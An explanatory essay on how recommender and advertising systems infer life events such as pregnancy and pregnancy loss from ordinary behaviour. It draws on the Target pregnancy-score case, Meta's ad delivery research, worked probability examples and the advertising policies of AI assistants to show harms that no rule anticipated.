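# Harms from life-event inference in recommender systems that no rule anticipated

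## Life events, recommender systems and harms no rule named

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, products, memories or advertisements each person sees on a social network, in an online shop or on a streaming service. It bases these choices on records of people's behaviour, which changes when their lives change. A life event here means a change such as a pregnancy, a pregnancy loss, an illness, a death in the family, a breakup or coming out. Since at least 2012, when press reports described how the American retailer Target predicted pregnancies from shopping records, the public has known that companies can estimate such events from ordinary behaviour. Some of these estimates have caused distress, often without anyone breaking a rule, because no rule covered what went wrong.

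In an invented example, a woman called Anna stops buying wine in March, buys folic acid, searches for "nausea six weeks" and watches all of a video about painting a nursery. These recorded acts are signals. A social network's software uses them to estimate that she is pregnant (inference). It scores the items it could show her by how likely she is to respond (ranking). From all the women a pram maker wants to reach, it picks Anna to see the pram (delivery). By April her feed is full of baby products, and she taps on a few. Each tap is a reaction, which the software records as a new signal (feedback). In May she miscarries. She stops tapping, but she pauses over a picture of a newborn, and the software records the pause too. The advertisements continue as if she were still pregnant, showing her maternity jeans in June, a cot in August and newborn nappies in October.

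Anna's situation is common. *Pregnancy Loss and Unethical Algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) puts pregnancy loss at one in four pregnancies and describes much the same sequence, including advertisements that advance with the expected stage of the pregnancy. The paper is a short argument and contains no measurements. In a University of Queensland news article (2025), a researcher, Dr Newton, describes women who saw advertisements for prams or nappies after a miscarriage because they had searched for those items while pregnant. Dr Newton calls this evidence anecdotal. Examples are easy to find but, judging by these two accounts, nobody has measured how often this happens.

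### From signals to an inference

Signals also come from outside the feed. Dr Newton lists the accounts people follow, the posts they like, the short videos they watch, and the customer information that businesses upload to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works on Facebook. An advertiser can upload customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, or place tracking code on its website, and Facebook matches those people to their accounts. The advertiser can then ask for a "lookalike" audience of other users who share the customers' common qualities. Anna's folic acid can therefore affect what she sees on a network where she has never mentioned her health.

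A life-event inference is a system's estimate, explicit or implicit in its internal numbers, that a person is going through a life event. Explicit estimates are a commercial product. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) lists "life events such as pregnancy", along with purchases and voting intentions, among the things that internet platforms predict for themselves and their business customers. Google's help pages for advertisers offer audiences built around graduating, moving house and getting married, and a separate segment for new parents. Google estimates who belongs in each. These audiences are commercially useful because one life event tends to set off many purchases, according to the same pages. Someone about to move will probably need furniture, a removal firm and a mortgage within a few months. New parents are also attractive because they are less loyal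 to particular brands and worry about whether they are doing well as parents, according to Marketplace's *How the algorithm exploits new parents* (2026).

The buried kind of inference is harder to identify. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Meta researchers, describes a list of 72 numbers that Meta keeps for each user and uses to rank advertisements. The list condenses information such as the pages a person has liked and how often she has clicked on an advertisement, and it contains the great majority of what Meta knows about her that is relevant to ad targeting. If pregnancy changes which advertisements Anna responds to, her numbers will tend to move towards those of other pregnant women, and the software will treat her much as it treats them, even if no single number represents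 pregnancy. One could object that such a system has only predicted clicks and has inferred nothing about pregnancy. This distinction makes little difference to Anna, but it is important for anyone writing a rule, because there is no entry marked "pregnant" to delete.

### Ranking by predicted response

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, several of whom build such systems for a living, give a simplified account of how most large recommenders work. Moderation comes first: people and software remove the items that violate the platform's policies. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining stock, which may run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the highest scores fill the feed, often after a last adjustment for variety. The score is typically a weighted sum,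 roughly of this form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(long pause) + … + other signals

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in that way, and each w is a weight the company sets. The other signals might include the credibility of the source.

The social network X has published its ranking code, and PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, lists the fifteen responses that the code predicts for every post. They include likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent looking, as well as negative responses such as "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. The list does not include distress. The closest responses are the negative ones, which register only if the user acts on the post.

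Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal use of a platform that people think correlates with value to someone, whether the user or the company. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, and it can be right on average but wrong for Anna in May. A long look at a newborn usually means interest, but the recorded length of Anna's look would be the same whatever she felt.

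### Targeting, delivery and feedback

In advertising, the platform shares the choice of who sees what with the advertiser. The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as women between 25 and 40 in a certain city or people on an uploaded list, which is called targeting. The platform then chooses who within that audience sees the advertisement, which is called delivery. It has to choose because, as *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting (2024)* points out, budgets are seldom large enough to reach everyone targeted. Its choice is meant to serve both the advertiser's stated goal, such as clicks or sales, and its own goals, such as increasing the time people spend on the site.

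Meta chooses which advertisements to show by auction, Burtch and colleagues explain. Each time a space opens in someone's feed, Meta compares all the advertisements aimed at that person and picks the one with the highest total value. That value combines the advertiser's bid with a relevance measure, which covers the predicted chance of the outcome the advertiser wants and an assessment of the advertisement's quality.

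A simplified auction with invented numbers shows how this might go for Anna. It ignores quality and ranks each advertisement by its bid multiplied by the predicted chance that she will click. A hardware shop bids $2.00 a click and the model predicts a 1% chance, so its advertisement is worth 2 cents. The pram maker bids $1.50 and the model predicts 4%, so its advertisement is worth 6 cents and wins. Suppose that she stops clicking after the miscarriage and the prediction for the pram falls by half. The pram advertisement is then worth 3 cents and still wins. It loses only when the prediction drops below about 1.3%, and until then the system is working as its engineers intended. The quality assessment might not help her much either, since it draws on past feedback and on whether the content is appropriate, and a pram advertisement presumably does well on both.

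It was unclear how much delivery could shape an advertisement's audience without targeting until Ali and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook and tracked who received them. They kept the target audience and bid the same and varied the content. Advertisements about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and those about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women. They then made some of the images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data stayed in the file. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have reacted to images they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used those classifications to steer delivery.

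Those experiments are from 2019, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery (2025)* still reports that such skew can arise when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers ran competing campaigns on randomly divided users. In 22% of their comparisons, the people who saw the campaigns differed by more than a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Part of that gap came from the advertisers, whose campaigns often differed in budget or targeting as well as content, and it shrank considerably when the settings matched. Ali and colleagues' experiments are therefore clearer evidence that delivery sorts people by itself. They measured gender and race, not pregnancy, but the same process should pick up any trait that predicts a response. A pram maker could target all women between 25 and 40,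 never mention pregnancy, and still reach mostly women like Anna.

A user's reactions then change what she sees next. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 32 automated TikTok accounts in the spring of 2026, each restricted to one kind of interaction, and recorded 42,819 videos. Advertisements made up 29.4% of the videos overall. Liking and sharing raised that proportion to as much as 37.6%, but commenting did not have that effect. The proportion also rose steadily the longer an account was in use. These results show how a user can change the advertising she sees through acts she would not connect with advertising. They concern the quantity of advertising more than its subject, so they do not show that a user who pauses over one pram will see more prams.

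### Three ways for a harm to be unforeseen

A rule here means any written limit on a recommender system, whether a law, a platform's policy or a design constraint, such as a line of code that drops an interest category after thirty days without a purchase. The definition is broad because a statute and a line of code can both fail because the writer did not think of a particular outcome.

An unforeseen harm is a kind of harm that no rule in force named when it occurred. Someone may still have predicted it, or been able to. An unintended harm can also be expected, though people often confuse "unintended" with "unexpected". A doctor, for example, does not intend a drug's side effects but usually knows about them. Three situations fit the definition of an unforeseen harm, and each needs its own name.

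A harm is *unimagined* if nobody had thought of it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) takes the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and applies it to designers who miss a harm that looks predictable in hindsight. It reviews 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had just begun to ask authors for a statement of possible harms. Many authors took harm to mean war, mass disaster or damage to a company, and the statements often left out harms to individuals. The sample is small and covers researchers rather than advertising staff, but someone who thinks of harm on that scale will not think of the harm an advertisement for a pram can do to one person.

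A harm is *unwritten* if somebody had thought of it but no rule followed. Anna's would be unwritten today. Golpayegani asked in 2021 whether advertisements should go on for months after an early miscarriage, and the journalist Gillian Brockell had already written an open letter to technology companies on the subject in 2018. A harm can stay unwritten because of neglect or because the rule is hard to write. Golpayegani argues that platforms could easily recognise a loss from searches and support groups, but this would require another life-event inference, about something more private than the pregnancy. Stray and colleagues describe the same conflict over illness, where privacy is a reason not to try to infer a disease, but early information might help the person who has it.

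A harm is *unreached* if a rule against a similar harm existed but did not cover the mechanism that produced this one. After journalists showed that advertisers could exclude ethnic groups from seeing housing advertisements, Facebook banned advertisers from using certain attributes to target those advertisements. Ali and colleagues note that many attributes outside the ban achieved the same result. Their experiments also showed skew arising in delivery, which limits on targeting do not cover.

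Each of the real cases below fits at least one of these categories. The sorting is provisional because it depends on who knew what and when, which outsiders can rarely see. An internal memo could show that someone had foreseen a harm classed as unimagined, which would make it an unwritten one. Sorting the cases is still useful because the remedies differ. Better foresight would not help with a harm that people had already described in public, and even a strict rule about targeting would not change delivery.

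### The missing entries

Anna's case shows a general problem with lists of forbidden outcomes. They protect only against what they include, and a ranking system searches for the highest score among everything else. Moderation judges items, so it could not have helped her. The pram advertisement was fine in itself and did harm only because it was shown to her in that month.

Longer lists help up to a point. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommenders from four earlier lists, added items by hand and revised the result with about forty members of an industry and civil-society partnership. They doubt that a complete list is possible. Boyarskaya and colleagues add that checklists tend to be too general for any particular product and may narrow the range of harms people consider.

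A platform could instead list what is allowed, and personalise advertising only by approved subjects such as sport or travel. That would have spared Anna without anyone having to think of miscarriage. It would also take pram advertisements away from expectant parents who find them useful. Boyarskaya and colleagues make the more general objection that the uses designers consider safe may not serve everyone. Most large platforms do the opposite, prohibiting some uses and choosing freely among the rest.

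Metrics can miss the same harms as the rules. According to Stray and colleagues, companies commonly test a change on a small group of users, check whether the chosen metrics improve, and set numerical limits on how far other metrics may fall. These limits cannot catch a harm that no metric measures. Anna's pauses may even improve the chosen metrics and so count in favour of the change that caused them.

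Entries missing from a list are hard to find because nothing on the list shows what they are, and timing makes it harder. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed in 1982 that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. People have looked for missing entries in tests before release, in collections of recorded incidents and in the accounts of those affected. A tester would have needed to think of miscarriage to test for it, and whoever keeps the incident records would have needed to accept that a pram advertisement can be an incident. Anna knows what went wrong, but she would have to tell someone who could see that her complaint was about a missing rule.

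## How systems infer a life event from ordinary behaviour

Unlike the social network in Anna's example, Target set out to find pregnant women. In 2002 two colleagues from marketing asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had just joined the retailer, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, describes what Pole built and why the marketers wanted it. New parents are open to changing where they shop, but birth records in the United States are usually public, so many retailers contact new parents at once. Target hoped to reach them first, in the second trimester, when most women begin to buy maternity clothes and prenatal vitamins.

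### Target's pregnancy score

Target already kept a record of each shopper where it could, under a code called a Guest ID. It added to the record each time she paid by credit card, used a coupon, called the help line, opened an email from the company or visited its website. The record also included her age, whether she was married, where she lived and an estimate of her salary. Target could buy further details, such as her job history and the magazines she read.

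To learn which purchases go with pregnancy, Pole needed customers Target already knew were pregnant. He found them in its baby-shower registry, where women had given their due dates. These women were his training examples, cases with a known answer that a statistician uses to find the patterns that go with it. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and many stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements in the first 20 weeks. Close to the birth, they tended to buy scent-free soap, extra-big bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths.

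No single one of these products is strong evidence of pregnancy, since plenty of people buy lotion. Pole combined about 25 of them into a "pregnancy prediction" score. Duhigg does not give the formula, but a common method is to weight each product by how much more often pregnant women buy it, add up the weights for everything a shopper has bought and convert the total into a probability. The same data can be used to estimate the due date. If registered women usually start buying a product 26 weeks before the birth, a shopper who starts buying it today is probably due in about 26 weeks, and combining several such products narrows the range.

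A Target employee gave Duhigg the invented example of Jenny Ward, a 23-year-old in Atlanta. In March she buys cocoa-butter lotion, a handbag large enough for nappies, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug. The employee put the chance that she is pregnant at, say, 87%, with a due date in late August. That date would make her about 15 weeks into a 40-week pregnancy in early March, roughly when the registered women were buying more lotion. The 87% is part of the invented example, though people sometimes quote it as the model's accuracy.

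Pole scored every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. Target could then send each woman coupons to suit her stage of pregnancy. It first tested mailings on a small random sample, and an executive told Duhigg that some of the women reacted badly. The company began placing lawn mowers next to nappies and wineglasses next to baby clothes in the mailings, so that the selection looked random. The executive said women used the coupons as long as they did not think Target had been spying on them.

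The training examples probably limited how well this worked. The registered women had all told Target they were pregnant, while the marketers had asked about women who had not. A teenager hiding a pregnancy from her parents is unlikely to shop like a woman planning a baby shower, and Duhigg mentions no test of the score's accuracy for women who had not told Target.

When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to identify which. There is still good evidence for the model, because Pole, a Target manager with a team of 40, had described it at the trade conference Predictive Analytics World more than a year before the article came out. In his talk, *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* (2010), Pole said that Target predicted when women were due, and that its models added 30%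 to the number of women it knew or suspected to be pregnant. Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012) summarises the recording.

That 30% is less impressive than the popular story suggests. For every 1,000 women who had told Target they were pregnant or joined a registry, the models added about 300, so more than three quarters of the names came from the women themselves. The figure also counts suspected pregnancies, so it doesn't show how many of the 300 were actually pregnant.

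### The father and the coupons

Duhigg writes that about a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with a mailer advertising maternity clothes and nursery furniture, addressed to his daughter. She was still at school, and he wanted to know whether the store was encouraging her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and rang a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

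Duhigg's source is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. He does not name the father, the daughter or the manager either, and Target did not confirm any of it. The story became famous through a Forbes article by Kashmir Hill, "How Target Figured Out A Teen Girl Was Pregnant Before Her Father Did". Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, notes that Hill was only reporting on Duhigg's article, and blames her headline for the intense media coverage. Vice called the story almost too good to be true and then told it as fact. Details also changed in the retelling. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* places the family in Atlanta, where the fictional Jenny Ward lives.

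The headline is a stronger claim than Duhigg made. Target "figured out" the pregnancy only if the coupons came from Pole's score, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. An angry father may still have come into a shop with baby coupons, and his daughter may well have been pregnant. Eric Siegel, who founded the conference and introduced Duhigg to Pole, objects in a book chapter reprinted by Piatetsky that Duhigg places the anecdote next to the model without showing a link between them. Siegel has an interest in the reputation of predictive analytics, but his objection is correct.

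Piatetsky reports another objection from Siegel, that a mailing based on the score should not have caught the father's eye because Target hid its baby offers among unrelated ones. But Duhigg writes that Target began mixing its offers after testing how women reacted, and he doesn't date the change, so the father could have received an earlier, undisguised mailing. Siegel also suggests that Target may have put the daughter in the wrong marketing group by accident.

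Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that everyone on Target's mailing list might have received such coupons. A mailing sent to enough households will eventually reach a pregnant teenager, and people will talk about her household rather than the others. Harford quotes Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built similar models for retailers, on the unheard stories of women who received baby coupons but were not pregnant.

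Fraser (2020) went further with the headline "Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did". The objections from Siegel and Fung do not disprove the story, but they leave it unproven, and that is reason enough not to use it as evidence of what the model could do. Albert (2015) says in *But What Did the Daughter Think?* that the story is still important to tell. If it is true, the daughter is the person whose secret came out, and she is the only person in it whose view Duhigg does not report.

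### A score that is mostly wrong and still pays

Fung's point about false alarms follows from arithmetic. Target has not published an error rate, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a retailer scores 100,000 shoppers, of whom 2% are pregnant. The score correctly flags 80% of the pregnant shoppers and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
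| Not pregnant | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 4,540 flags are correct, or about 35%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged shopper is pregnant:

P(pregnant | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.35

Even a 3% error rate wrongly flags more people than the retailer is looking for, because it applies to a group 49 times as large. The same problem arises with any life event that is rare at a given moment, as most are.

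The marketer can profit from this level of accuracy. A flagged shopper is about 18 times as likely to be pregnant as a shopper picked at random. Suppose each booklet costs $1 to send and brings in an average of $20 in extra profit if the recipient is pregnant, and nothing otherwise. Mailing all 100,000 shoppers would cost $100,000 and bring in $40,000. Mailing only the 4,540 flagged shoppers would cost $4,540 and bring in $32,000. Harford argues that even a modest gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money, and warns against mistaking profit for omniscience.

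The marketer may even prefer the less accurate list, because a wrong flag costs the retailer only a dollar, regardless of any harm to the woman who opens the envelope. Suppose that a stricter version of the score catches 60% of the pregnant shoppers and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It gives 1,200 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so more than half are now right. But the profit after postage falls from $27,460 to $21,820, because the retailer loses 400 good customers to save a few thousand dollars on booklets.

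For many of the 2,940, the error is harmless. Someone with eczema who buys scent-free soap will throw the coupons away. It could be much worse for a woman who has spent two years trying to conceive, or for a teenager whose father opens the post and concludes that she is pregnant. Fung thinks the real reason Target mixed its offers was that it knew many of the booklets would go to women who were not pregnant. The executive said it was because women dislike feeling watched. Both could be true. Either way, a woman who thinks the nappy coupon is a random offer has no reason to complain about a wrong inference, so the retailer hears about fewer of its mistakes.

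### Inference without a label

Pole's score explicitly estimated how likely each Target shopper was to be pregnant, and someone inside the company could look it up, correct it or delete it. The large advertising platforms can get much the same result without such a score.

In a simplified example, a platform describes each user with two numbers and each advertisement with two more, and predicts a response by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The software adjusts all of these numbers until the predictions fit past clicks, and nobody decides what any of them means. A pram advertisement ends up with (0.9, 0.1). In February Anna has (0.1, 0.6), which gives the pram a score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. By April her searches and clicks have changed her numbers to (0.8, 0.5), and the pram scores 0.77. Her first number has risen because she now behaves like other people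 who click on prams. It would also rise for a midwife, or for a man whose daughter is expecting. Real systems use longer lists, such as Meta's 72 numbers.

Lookalike audiences also produce unlabelled inferences. Facebook builds them by finding users similar to the people on an advertiser's customer list. It does not publish what it counts as similar, but *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* cites earlier research in which the new audiences kept the demographic and political leanings of the original lists. A list of people who have just bought prams would presumably produce an audience with many expectant parents, even if nobody at Facebook or the advertiser selected for pregnancy.

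Castleman and Korolova (2024) explain in *Why am I Still Seeing This* that Meta's Advantage+ requires even less from advertisers, who need not specify any ages, interests or other criteria. Meta's software finds the audience from people's past purchases and browsing, and from how similar users have reacted to advertisements. They think the change was partly a response to pressure to protect people. Apple had restricted tracking on its phones, and civil-rights settlements over job and housing advertisements had helped push Facebook into removing thousands of targeting categories. Facebook still had to find buyers for its advertisers, and it turned to methods that do not need categories.

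Castleman and Korolova suspect that this is why Facebook's ad controls work badly for users. In their experiment, asking to "See less" of a topic did not significantly reduce the advertisements on it. The setting acts on named interests, and Advantage+ may assemble an audience from behaviour without using any. They could not inspect the software, but their hypothesis fits what Meta has published about the tool.

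A rule against a label works when the system stores that label. If a law had forbidden Target to score shoppers for pregnancy, the company could have deleted the score and an inspector could have checked that it was gone. Under the same law, the toy platform would have no score to delete. Its engineers could remove the first number, but once they refitted the model to the same clicks, the remaining numbers would capture much of the same information. To check whether pregnant women still saw more prams, an inspector would need to know which users were pregnant, and the platform could supply that only by creating the label the law forbids. The inspector could instead use volunteers who disclose their pregnancies, at least for a test.

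Even when a label exists, it can be wrong and still let advertisers target a particular group. Facebook had an interest category for the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, and *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* found that the users in it were predominantly Black, probably because Facebook had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. The category was probably wrong about these users' taste in films, but an advertiser could have used it to reach or avoid Black users. Facebook had by then removed targeting by ethnicity and by several sensitive subjects, including health causes and sexual orientation. In the five weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, American political advertisers spent millions of dollars on interests with a strong racial or partisan skew.

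Even if a system has no explicit pregnancy score, a rule could still limit the signals that go in, for example by keeping searches about symptoms out of advertising, or the advertisements that come out, for example by showing prams only to people who ask for them. Either limit would affect many people who are not pregnant, unlike a rule about a pregnancy score.

### Conversations with AI assistants

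People tell AI assistants about life events in plain words, which leaves much less to infer. As of late 2026, companies differ in how much they use these conversations for advertising.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended the test to other countries. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertisements appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, while its other plans have none. The software selects them using the current conversation. If the user has personalised advertising switched on, it can also use past conversations, ChatGPT's stored memories about the user and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. With personalisation off, it can still use the current conversation but none of these. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says they have no influence on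 the answers.

The matching works without labels here too. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation where their product might be relevant, and OpenAI tells them that these "context hints" guide the software but are not exact keywords. A pram maker could reach someone talking about a nursery without naming pregnancy.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that, under OpenAI's European privacy policy, the company needs consent before it uses past conversations for advertising. To use the current conversation, it relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. The initial launch in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not include personalised advertisements.

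OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of some conversations, and its list comes closer to covering life events than most such rules do. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, exclude conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or relationship distress. If Anna told ChatGPT about her miscarriage, she should see no advertisement below the reply. The list does not include pregnancy itself. Morning sickness might count as a sensitive health condition, but a question about which pram fits in a small car probably would not.

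A passing reference to a sensitive subject may not rule out advertising. Anna might ask for help choosing curtains and mention that the room was going to be a nursery. Whether she could be shown an advertisement would depend on how the software weighed the remark. The exclusions also concern where advertisements may appear. OpenAI's help page says they will not appear near sensitive topics, but it does not say whether a remembered conversation about a miscarriage can affect which advertisement is chosen for a later conversation about curtains.

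These rules may change. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI changed its rules on health and finance advertising four times between March and August 2026. It now accepts some health advertisers in the United States case by case, including sellers of medical tests and dietary supplements, but still bars their ads from conversations about personal health.

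Any such exclusion depends on software that can recognise the conversation. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system, separate from OpenAI's, that decides whether a conversation is a suitable moment for an advertisement. Its developers collected 30,000 conversations that people had labelled for this purpose. They found that product-related words could trigger an advertisement even when the user was not shopping. Better instructions and ordinary training on examples did not easily fix this, but a further stage of training that rewarded correct decisions reduced the false triggers. The developers were mainly concerned with commercial intent. However, "pram" is also a product word, and a similar error would put an advertisement below a message from someone who writes that she cannot face returning the pram.

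*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced it would use text and voice conversations with its AI tools to choose advertisements on its social networks, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. Meta said it would exclude sensitive topics such as health, sexual orientation and political views. The paper questions how the company will apply these exclusions in practice. The examples of excluded topics it quotes do not include bereavement or breakups, and a conversation about furnishing a nursery could count as home decoration.

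*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the different choices other companies have made. Microsoft shows advertisements in Copilot, separate from the answers. Google uses its existing auction and signals to place them around the AI summaries on its search pages and, in some countries, within the summaries. Anthropic has said that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

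An assistant without advertisements can still pass information to advertising companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Wang (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into a range of chatbots and recorded the data that left the browser. Fifteen of the chatbots sent the web address or an identifier of the conversation to outside advertising, analytics or social-media services. Several also exposed the user's name or email address, sometimes through customer-support or advertising code built into the page. An identifier is not the text of a conversation, and the recordings do not show what the recipients did with it. But an email address lets an advertising company connect a visitor with a profile it already holds.

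## How systems misread pregnancy loss, bereavement and breakups

A correct inference can become wrong when a person's life changes again. The journalist Gillian Brockell was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. *Woman writes open letter to tech companies about advertising* (Ritschel, 2018) reports on the letter she wrote afterwards and lists the signals she thought had revealed her pregnancy. She had used the Instagram hashtags #30weekspregnant and #babybump, clicked on Facebook advertisements for maternity wear, set up an Amazon registry and searched Google for baby-safe crib paint. When she came home from hospital and picked up her phone, she saw the same kinds of advertisements as before.

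After a pregnancy loss, people were shown advertisements based on a pregnancy that had ended. Facebook made a different mistake with a bereaved father in 2014, when its software treated a popular photograph as a happy one. After a breakup, Facebook could hide a former partner but still show the user that partner's friends and relatives.

### Stillbirth and advertisements for new mothers

Brockell's letter also lists the signs of her loss. She had searched for "baby not moving" and looked up whether she was having Braxton Hicks contractions, the practice contractions of late pregnancy. She then posted nothing for three days, which was unusual for her. Her announcement contained the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", and her friends replied with teardrop emoticons. She asked why companies that could detect her pregnancy had not detected her loss.

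One reason may be that no single company had all the evidence of her loss. Google had her searches, while the announcement and the replies were on social media. The signs of pregnancy were scattered too, but each company needed only one of them. A baby registry or a click on maternity wear is enough to prompt an advert for prams, and systems built to sell things already record both. A sad post affects advertising only if somebody has built software to detect such posts and connected it to the advertising system.

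BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that Brockell clicked to say she did not want to see the advertisements because they were not relevant to her. She then saw advertisements for nursing bras, pushchairs and DVDs about getting a baby to sleep through the night, and concluded that the software had inferred she had given birth. Experian, a credit-monitoring company, also emailed her an invitation to finish registering her child for lifetime credit tracking, although she had never started the registration.

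Her conclusion is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could check it. Shops also sell nursing bras and pushchairs to women in the last weeks of pregnancy, so she might have seen advertisements for them anyway. The timing slightly favours her explanation. Her letter gives her due date as 24 January, in a line quoted by the pregnancy charity Tommy's in *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*. Advertisements timed to that date would not have moved on to sleepless newborns by early December.

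Software that learns from other women's behaviour would also tend to make this mistake. The United States has 24,000 stillbirths a year, according to Brockell's letter, and it had about 3.8 million live births in 2018, or nearly 160 for each stillbirth. When a woman late in pregnancy stops wanting maternity clothes, the most likely reason is that she has had her baby. A new mother would also call those clothes irrelevant, so Brockell's answer did not distinguish her from one.

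Facebook's head of advertising suggested a setting that hides parenting ads, but Brockell found it unnecessarily complicated to use. She told Good Morning America that users had never asked the companies to turn such ads on.

### How long silence takes to count as evidence

A pregnancy produces many commercial signals, but after a loss a woman mostly stops buying and searching for baby things. Software then has little evidence of the loss except that she stopped, and she would also stop if she were on holiday or had already bought everything she needed.

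Suppose a platform tried to estimate whether a pregnancy it had detected had since ended. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) cites research finding that 17% of pregnancies in the United States end in miscarriage or stillbirth. Some of those losses happen before any software has detected the pregnancy, so this example assumes a starting probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9 that the pregnancy has ended.

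A week counts as silent if the platform records nothing related to babies. Suppose that 90% of weeks are silent after a loss, compared with 60% during a continuing pregnancy. A silent week is then 1.5 times as likely after a loss, and by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after n silent weeks = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

| Silent weeks | Odds that the pregnancy has ended | Probability |
|---|---|---|
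| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 56% |

The odds of a loss pass even only in the sixth week, and they can fall much faster than they rise. A week with some baby-related activity is a quarter as likely after a loss as without one (10% against 40%), so it divides the odds by four. If the woman pauses over a picture of a newborn after three silent weeks, as Anna did, and the software counts the pause as interest, the odds drop from 0.38 to 0.09, below their starting value.

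One clear signal could be stronger evidence of a loss than weeks of silence. If a search such as "baby not moving" were 50 times more likely after a loss than without one, it would raise the probability of a loss from 10% to 85%. For Brockell it might not have been enough, because stillbirth is much rarer than early miscarriage. Starting from a probability of about 0.6%, the same search would raise it to only 24%. Silence alone would take 13 weeks to raise it above 50%, and she had about eight weeks left until her due date. Her announcement would have confirmed the loss immediately if the advertising software had used it.

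The advertisements could continue even after the estimated chance of a loss passed 50%. In the invented auction earlier, the pram advertisement started with a 4% predicted chance of a click and kept winning until the prediction fell below about 1.3%. Suppose the 4% allows for a 10% chance of a loss, and only women who are still pregnant click. The advertisement then keeps winning for seven silent weeks and loses the auction in the eighth.

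A company that took distress into account would stop advertising prams sooner. If showing a pram to a woman after a loss did four times as much harm as showing it to a pregnant woman did good, the company should stop when the odds that she has had a loss reach 1 to 4, which takes two weeks. If it did ten times as much harm, the company should never show her the advertisement, because the starting odds of 1 to 9 are already too high. But at those starting odds, nine out of ten women are still pregnant, and some of them would have found the advertisement useful.

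This example is greatly simplified, and its weekly rates and factor of 50 are invented. It treats each silent week as independent evidence, although one holiday could explain three of them, and it ignores how the risk of a loss changes during a pregnancy. There is no particular reason for real advertising software to calculate the odds of a loss. Silence would also be stronger evidence of a loss after the due date, because parents usually keep shopping for a new baby. The reporter Chabeli Carrazana told Marketplace about scrolling on her phone at two in the morning with a fussy baby, wondering whether she had bought the wrong thing.

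Some losses leave clear signals. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* reports that some women disclose miscarriages and stillbirths on Twitter. Fertility apps have more direct evidence, because users can log the loss itself. In *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) entered scripted information into 20 Android apps and recorded what the apps sent to advertising services. Logging a pregnancy produced 2,663 requests to those services, at least 2.5 times as many as logging anything else, including a loss. The scripts could account for part of the difference if logging a pregnancy opened more screens.

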